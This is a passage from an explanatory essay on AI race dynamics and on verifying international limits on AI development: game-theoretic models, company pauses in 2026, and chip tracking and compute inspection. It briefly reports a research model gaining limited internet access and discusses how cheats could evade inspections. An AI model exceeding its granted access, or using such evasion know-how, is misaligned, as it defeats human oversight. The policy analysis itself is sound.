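Part of this disagreement concerns whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. By Anthropic's figures, AI already does about a quarter of the company's research and development with little supervision, which suggests faster progress. The two results are compatible, since a company's research includes a lot of engineering that is easy to check. But if AI can do most of that engineering, progress could speed up considerably before any agent writes a good paper.

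*AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of the direct replies to *AI as Normal Technology*, attributes that essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may explain why people share the essay, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

A better reply is that AI can often do harm even if people have not adopted it. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic system, test it and train its doctors before patients benefit. But the OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without anyone in Australia having to do anything, and human institutions slowed only the response. A government in a race could also waive some of the rules that delay adoption by its own armed forces.

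Resilience also helps only with harms that people survive. Banks can repay fraud victims and a city can recover from a power cut, but no one would be left to recover from human extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely therefore needs some way to prevent it. People who think it unlikely can reasonably spend more on resilience, because it protects against many smaller harms and against AI from countries that sign no agreement.

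The resilience view is compatible with international institutions, and some of its aims would be hard to achieve without them. A flaw in widely used software threatens every country that runs it, and a disease that spreads in a country with poor laboratories can reach others. Dealing with these threats requires shared warnings and help for poorer governments, but not an authority that can stop a superpower from training a model. An institution with this role would be close to the modest agency that Chesterman and Hall propose.

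## Does competition make developers less careful?

Aschenbrenner, who wants a long American lead, expects developers in a close race to neglect safety. So do supporters of a joint project, who want no rival, and Bostrom, who fears a disaster that nobody wants. The payoff table for two developers showed how a race could lead to this neglect, but it allowed only two choices, working carefully or rushing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose any level in between and calculates how much care they would still take in a race.

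### A race with degrees of safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

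A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's margin D (the paper uses the Greek letter Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − D. Overtaking therefore gives the follower at most s − D, the chance that its hastier AI works. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower stays back if

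s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or total safety if D is at least e.

With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the follower could expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from holding back. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, the follower can expect 0.2 either way and no longer gains by overtaking, but the risk of disaster is 60%. With an enmity of 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the risk is 80%. The leader wins in both cases, and the risk comes from the safety it gives up to avoid being overtaken.

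When enmity is 0.5, both teams could do better by agreeing on total safety. The leader would still win and get 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But when enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing either way and has no reason to agree. This is a strong argument for promising the losers a share of the benefits. The promise lowers enmity, which reduces the risk in a race and gives the follower a reason to sign an agreement.

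#### More teams, more skill, more knowledge

The margin between teams varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk. Their formulas give these results when enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

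The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a team can close almost any capability gap by dropping precautions, but when it is high, many gaps are too wide for that, and the leader can be careful and still win.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they bring the front two closer together. With μ at 2, the average gap between the best team and the next is about 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

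The most surprising result is that knowing the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have to choose a safety level without knowing whether the race is close. In the middle column of the table, a team in this position that cut its precautions slightly would gain exactly as much from a better chance of winning as it would lose from a more dangerous victory, so it has no reason to start cutting. If the teams learn that they are almost level, each has a reason to cut its precautions to improve its chance of winning.

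In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, but it is sometimes higher when each team knows only its own capability than when they all know everyone's. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the average risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know everyone's.

Today's developers could not go back to being ignorant of their rivals' progress even if they wanted to, because customers and independent testers compare AI models within days of release. The formal model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can change theirs when they see what a rival is doing, and that matters a great deal.

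### Openness and the leader's margin

In 2017, Bostrom applied this reasoning to openness. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's margin shrinks. In the two-team model, if that margin falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while enmity stays at 0.5, the risk rises from 20% to 60%.

But openness can also reduce enmity. Bostrom noted that developers who expect to share fully in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. If enmity also fell by half, to 0.25, the risk would return to 20%. So openness makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the leader's margin.

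A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its work now and becoming secretive near the end of the race, when a lead matters most. But Bostrom pointed out that if the developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, nobody can treat its present openness as a promise to share advanced AI later.

Bostrom therefore preferred to judge each kind of openness separately. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may also be more useful for safety than for capability, because a developer can easily see whether its AI performs well but is more likely to fool itself about whether the AI is safe. Openness about a project's goals and management could build trust. Openness about capabilities would help governments prepare, though it might also intensify the race. He also suggested that developers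 own shares in one another.

### When developers can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays within what that knowledge can handle, but if either firm's AI goes beyond it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

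In a simple example based on their formulas, a firm developing at full speed advances by one unit a year, while safety knowledge advances by half a unit. Each unit the firm advances raises its own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge.

- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because both earn more on average by racing.
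- If the risk is between 5% and 10% a year, racing and pacing can each be stable. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- If the risk is above 10% a year, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

This supports the idea that fear of a shared disaster makes agreement easier. It also shows a problem that isn't in the 2013 model. In the low-risk case, the firms race because it is profitable, not because they are trapped, and the people who would lose from a disaster without sharing in the profits have no say. Shareholders may accept a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe that everyone else finds intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about society's losses.

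In this model secrecy encourages racing, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If a firm can keep its newest AI hidden for six months, it can abandon a safe pace and gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay in detection makes cooperation impossible. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A developer that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but if each can see whether the other has sped up, both have a reason not to. Evaluators working inside the companies could provide that visibility.

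#### How much faster is a race?

Gan (2026) tried to quantify the whole problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Slower development leaves more time for safety research.

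| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

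Developers race because finishing early makes them more likely to win the commercial prize, and because each considers only its own potential losses from the danger it creates, though a catastrophe would also destroy what its rivals have. These two forces multiply each other. Removing the prize cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each developer bear all the expected losses from the danger it adds cuts the risk to 33%.

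These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would choose the speed he had assumed. His results therefore can't show that competition has a large effect in reality, but they do show that if developers are racing this fast despite this much danger, impatience for profit and disregard for others' losses are far too weak to explain it.

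The model is more informative about remedies. If every developer had to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because racing developers would use the extra protection to go faster. Gan applies this to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. He also finds that a single developer slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

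Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about openness. In Gan's model, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom considers a case where openness brings rivals closer together but one can still win. Real publication is much closer to Bostrom's case, because companies release findings late and keep some private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals who would read whatever the companies published.

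#### When firms race for a bad prize, or wait

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources and divide it between speed and safety. When the pool is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which increases the risk. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each would rather nobody built it, but prefers building it first to letting a rival do so.

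Competition can also delay releases. According to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a firm may hold back a product to learn from its rivals' experiments. The advantage of being first encourages earlier release, and premature release becomes more likely when firms use similar technology. Bostrom expected developers who share code to build similar systems, so openness could also increase the danger by making premature release more likely.

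Tomasik's doubt about whether secretive rivals make faster progress is limited, because the same essay accepts that arms races generally speed up innovation. None of these models settles the matter, since they leave out most of the effort that secretive rivals waste by duplicating each other's work. But even if rivalry slowed everyone down, it would not necessarily make the leader more careful. In the 2013 model, the leader's care depends on its margin over the next team, which can be small even when both teams are slow.

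### Would winning be worth it?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because of what would happen to the leading country.

The leader would first have to escape the kind of attack that advocates of deterrence predict. It would be safe only if its rival did not understand what was coming, could not detect an enormous project, or thought it could still win. A rival that did not understand what was coming would give the leader no reason to race. Hiding such a large project is unlikely to work, and the rival would think it could still win only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Spies could also erase the lead by stealing the work, and security good enough to stop them would give the rival more reason to attack.

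The leader would then have to keep control of the system it had built. A decisive military advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, and the more sudden the jump, the less time there is to adapt methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people in command of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, voters and army as over its enemies.

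Katzke and Futerman assign values to the outcomes of the trust dilemma that these dangers create. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation of it.) If a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability p, it gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing. Holding back is better if p is more than one in nine, so even weak evidence that the rival will hold back would be enough to justify restraint.

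That threshold rises with the value of racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would cooperate. A government confident that it could win without a war and keep control would put the value closer to 9.

Another of their examples shows how a frightened government might still race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad. Racing then looks like the smaller risk. An agreement that cut China's chance of building one to 5% would make holding back the better choice. The argument therefore gives both countries good reason to seek an agreement but little reason to stop alone.

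In Katzke and Futerman's account, states can also agree that nobody will build superintelligence, which the teams in the 2013 model, *Racing to the Precipice*, cannot do. This option matters for a state that fears domination as much as extinction. Such a state has an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model, and if it is behind, it gains nothing by letting the leader proceed safely. For such states, a ban might be easier to negotiate than safety standards for a race that one of them expects to lose.

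The argument applies less well to companies. They can profit from a large market share without any military advantage, and other people would bear most of the losses from a war or catastrophe.

### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the theory some experimental support. People played developers who could choose safe or unsafe work. Players who were behind chose unsafe work more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Risk preferences alone did not explain the choices. The result resembles the case in the 2013 model where each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take more risks.

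*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game from Domingos and Han. In each round, safe work moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, a company that always chose unsafe work would move 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one that always chose safe work. At the end, a company that has done unsafe work may lose everything it earned.

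In this game, however, only the company that took the risks bears the loss, whereas the danger that most worries Bostrom would fall on everyone. The game can show that people gamble when they are behind, but not whether they would still gamble if they might also destroy the other players.

Some industries compete hard without becoming steadily more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses drug companies as an example. A company must test a drug extensively before selling it, and an unsafe drug may bring lawsuits and drive away doctors. In the terms of Gan's model, these rules make the company bear more of the harm it causes. AI developers face few such rules, and their customers find it hard to judge safety. The comparison suggests that governments could make competition less dangerous without ending it, although no lawsuit could compensate people for the worst outcomes.

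Governments may also loosen rules because they believe they are in a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth pursuing. They note that President Trump soon cancelled his predecessor's basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies. Six months later, the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race" that called for removing barriers to innovation. But the administration dislikes regulation for other reasons too, so this example doesn't show how much the idea of a race contributed.

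### What the companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The critics who organised a statement against the company in November cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The models would predict this change from a company with close rivals. A company that keeps a promise to stop alone falls behind its rivals and, if Gan is right, improves safety much less than a common rule would.

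Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise is still weak evidence that competition made it less careful. A company can withdraw a promise and continue to test its models just as thoroughly, and it may change its policy because it no longer thinks a lone pause would help. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the September call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for companies to slow down. They also cite a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier companies asking the US government to support international work on the tools that such a slowdown would need. These statements are consistent with people preferring restraint but being unable to trust their rivals, though they are also easy to make before anyone has to slow down.

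OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), it announced a two-week pause on 18 August in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

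The pauses contradict the simplest version of the theory, in which a developer in a tight race never stops. Taken literally, the 2013 model implies that two exactly equal teams with any enmity would take no precautions. The leading companies are close to equal, yet they clearly take some. This may be because their enmity is low, because many precautions barely slow development, or because they do not think the decisive part of the race has begun.

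But the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. In Bostrom's example, a safety method takes six months to build, which would require a stop about seven times as long. A company that is two months ahead can pause for two weeks without losing first place. OpenAI's September pause also followed a failure, so it does not show whether the company would stop for a danger that its researchers only predicted, or stay paused while a rival overtook it.

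In the third case, two rivals acted together. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings on weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they added that they were building safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

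So close competitors can agree on a limit when the danger is specific and both understand it. But these companies did not agree to slow down. Keeping a finding secret hurts a company much less than delaying its next model, and may even protect its lead. The companies were also under government pressure. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency had asked both to pause their cryptography research. Their joint statement announced no such pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few companies or one country, and a careful developer faces the same objection in any race.

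### Evidence that would settle it

None of the three cases can be compared with a similar one without close competitors, so nobody knows what Anthropic would have promised, or how long OpenAI would have paused, if no one had been close behind. Organizations can also be careless without competition, as the Soviet state was in running the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which had no commercial rival.

A better test would follow the same developer as its lead over rivals grew or shrank. Researchers would need to know how many days it tested each model before release, how much computing power it gave to safety work, and how often managers overruled staff who asked for more time. If competition reduces care, testing should become shorter or less thorough after a rival catches up, and recover when the rival falls behind. Researchers would also have to allow for better testing tools, which can shorten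 the work without making it worse.

The recall of Anthropic's two best models in June offers one way to test the theory that competition makes developers less careful. For almost three weeks, the company's rivals faced less competition for reasons unrelated to their own safety work. If they used those weeks to test more, that would support the theory. If they hurried to win Anthropic's customers, that would suggest that a chance to gain customers can make developers rush as much as a competitive threat does. The result would not be conclusive, since the rivals may have become more careful because they feared a recall too. Researchers would also need the companies' internal records.

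Even good evidence about ordinary products would leave some doubt about how developers would behave as they neared superintelligence, when the prize and the danger would both be larger. A short joint pause with reliable checks would provide better evidence. If all the leading developers kept to it when they could see that the others were doing the same, that would suggest distrust is the main obstacle, as Katzke and Futerman believe. If some cheated even though they knew their rivals had stopped, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors.

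## Could compliance be checked?

Plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement usually start with chips, which are hard to make and hard to run unnoticed in large numbers. Algorithms and finished models are harder to track, because an algorithm has no physical form to inspect and a model fits on a hard drive. If inspectors knew where nearly all the advanced AI chips were, and roughly what each group of chips was computing, they would know whether anyone was training a forbidden model.

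### Why chips

Few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that with so few suppliers, governments could track every new chip and halt production if tracking failed. Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, and their cooling towers are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres.

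The other ingredients of AI are worse targets for monitoring than chips. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that searching for data centres is also less reliable than tracking chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of them contain AI chips, and it is increasingly possible to train one model across several small sites.

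### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes chips for a data centre in Ohio. The factory records each chip's serial number, and inspectors compare how many chips leave with how many the factory could have made. This would catch a manufacturer that secretly sold part of its output, but it would miss every chip made before the agreement and might miss a weakness that a government had persuaded the manufacturer to build in.

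Each company that handles the chip then records who delivered it and who received it. When the chip reaches Ohio, its owner enters it in an international register. Inspectors visit to compare the register with the chips in the building, and they can do this by checking a sample. If the site should have 100,000 chips and the owner has secretly sent 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are gone, the chance falls to 26%.

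Between visits, cameras and jointly guarded gates could show whether anyone was removing chips. Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply received two thousandths of a second after the message was sent must come from within about 200 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can have another machine answer from the expected location while the real chip works somewhere else.

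*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates inspection visits as established but invasive, and timed replies as new and non-invasive. Governments could try both without a treaty, because the United States already needs to know where its exported chips end up.

### What the chips compute

A registered chip can still help to train a forbidden model, so owners would also have to declare their large computing jobs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four questions:

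- Did the declared jobs happen as the owner describes them?
- Did those jobs follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips?

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks and will pick the easiest. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations on three of the checks but 30% on the fourth, they would catch about 30% overall.

To answer the first question, inspectors can re-run random pieces of a job on computers they trust and compare the results. This exposes crudely faked records, but a skilled cheat might produce fakes that pass. To answer the second, inspectors can test the declared model and examine its training data and code, though this works only as well as the tests do.

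Answering the third question requires accounting for chip time, and a low limit on computation requires far more precise accounting than a high one. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of that time by using power meters and re-running samples. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. MIRI's draft treaty forbids any run above 10^24 operations, so the unaccounted time from a single month could hide a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^26, it would take more than six years of unaccounted time at the same rate to hide one.

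Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that needs no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. At one megabyte a second, for example, the outside link could carry more than 100,000 words of text each second, so the pod could go on answering customers' questions. But to train a trillion-parameter model together with other pods, it might have to send two terabytes after each round of adjustments, which would take 23 days. Developers could partly get round the limit by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, and the limit would also block legitimate work with video.

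Engineers are still adding to these methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic between a data centre's whole cluster and the outside world, instead of attaching a device to every chip. This would provide raw evidence on the first and third questions but would not help find undeclared chips.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle address all four questions.

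| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of what it runs. | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and inspectors may not trust the manufacturer. |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips. | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware. |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers compare it with the declared jobs. | The measurements are imprecise, and cheats may imitate permitted work. |
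| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence. | A violator may employ only a few loyal people. |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees. | Some people lie well. |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another. | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence. |

They also interviewed 18 experts, mainly to find mistakes in this plan. The security specialists had doubts about chip security. One said that outside researchers had broken every hardware security module, a component that exists only to protect secrets, that they had obtained. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Several experts added that in their usual work they can trust at least the designer, the manufacturer or the user, but here a government might have all three on its side.

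Checks that rely on people look more promising, because building a leading model takes many people. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. But this advantage is shrinking as AI takes over more of the work, and a government running a secret project would choose its staff carefully.

#### What inspectors could use now

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to prepare if governments were committed to it. A chip register, inspection visits and satellite searches would take less than a year, and jointly monitored gates less than two. They estimated two to four years for timed location checks and one to five years for seals that reveal tampering. A secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity.

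Most of what Baker and colleagues describe is not ready. They are still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government that doesn't trust a chip's report of its location can send someone to look at the chip. An agreement signed in a hurry would therefore have to rely on in-person inspections of data centres, which governments and companies will like much less than a discreet device. Little money has gone into developing such devices. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading family of them.

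### Chips nobody has declared

Undeclared chips are the weakest point in all these plans. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it may not be.

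The danger depends on how many chips someone can hide and which limit they want to break. The times in this table assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | What might reveal them | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very little, since they fit in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 3 years |
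| 10,000 | Cooling towers and a steady 10-megawatt load | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | The same signs on ten times the scale | 3 hours | 12 days |

In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The owners were not trying to hide any of the sites. If a state did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they admit that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can.

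Hiding from one kind of check can increase exposure to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss but which only a few companies know how to build, so the owner would have to trust those companies' employees to keep it secret. Finding hidden chips is hardest when an agreement begins, which is also when trust is lowest. It gets easier if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, because the hidden stock then cannot grow, and its chips wear out and fall behind newer ones.

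### When the same computing goes further

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10^26 operations could train a model that would have needed 36 times as many two years earlier. A fixed cap on training compute would therefore permit more capable models every year.

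Some proposed caps on training compute may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Forethought's plan for a joint project restricts outside training only above 10^27, ten times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban runs above 10^27, though both would require a licence from 10^25.

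In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user concluded that unmonitored computing power might already be enough to be dangerous, or might be soon. A reply pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models may have needed more computing power. An outsider with the same number of chips would also lack Anthropic's methods and data. But 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, and a determined state might be able to hide that many chips.

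#### Lowering the cap

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that a panel of experts lower the limit as algorithms improve. Whenever a model matched an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less computing, the panel would know roughly how far to lower it. The European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law.

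A falling cap soon becomes very hard to enforce. To offset sixfold yearly progress, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10^22 after two years and to 10^22 after about two years and seven months. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep undeclared, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

A cap on the size of training runs might slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If an agreement kept all runs small, developers might gain less from new ideas than they do today. Nobody has measured how much less. Davidson was asking whether AI could rapidly speed up its own improvement,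 and he thought the effect was probably small.

OpenAI has proposed limiting how well a model can predict text. Such a limit would avoid part of this problem, because a model's prediction score improves whether the developer uses more computing or better algorithms. Kaplan objects that the score leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, such as skill at writing code or solving scientific problems. Inspectors could measure only the models that developers showed them, so they would still have to look for hidden chips.

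Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They propose inspecting the most advanced projects so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If defenders needed longer, governments could restrict chip production and perhaps the largest experiments with new algorithms.

### Checking research

The other way to keep a cap useful is to slow the improvement of algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft, asks how anyone could enforce that and lists 28 possible mechanisms, some of which only support verification. The mechanisms cover secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips and the spread of dangerous knowledge.

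Research is much easier to hide than training. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually want to test them at scale. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on declared chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Secret research could continue, but its results could then be used only on hidden chips, not in the world's largest data centres.

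He relies mostly on informers and spies to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informer's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search suspected sites, though no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to demand a short-notice inspection.

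Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies to human researchers, who number perhaps in the tens of thousands. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so it may have no researchers who could resign, talk to journalists or ask for asylum.

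Scher shares the worry that governments could misuse such monitoring, and he is unsure how well countries could verify limits on research. His evidence suggests that they could probably stop large companies from openly doing restricted research but would struggle to find a small team doing it for a government.

### Stolen models and exposed secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the training that inspectors watch for. The thief can run the model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, or train it further. MIRI's draft limits further training to 10^23 operations, which 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed in just over a day.

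Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitor everything that leaves. The slow connections that keep pods out of a shared training run would also hinder theft. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to send out two terabytes of weights. These measures could protect future models but would not recover a copy already stolen, and Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state.

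Inspectors are a risk because they need the code, the data and often the weights to re-run a job properly. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running jobs in a small computer centre that both sides control. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected country would supervise the room and check everything that left it. The centre would report only whether the developer had complied. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related technique with Anthropic, using chips that let two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. Those chips might not withstand an attack by a major power.

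A sensor in a data centre could also contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. To guard against this, both sides could agree on one simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Telling a rival where the data centres are might help it choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### How much detection would deter cheating?

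The more decisive governments expect superintelligence to be, the closer to certain detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping an agreement is worth 50 to a government, cheating successfully is worth 100 and getting caught leaves it with 20. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passes 62.5%. If successful cheating would bring world dominance worth 1,000, that threshold rises to about 97%. Harsher punishment would lower both figures.

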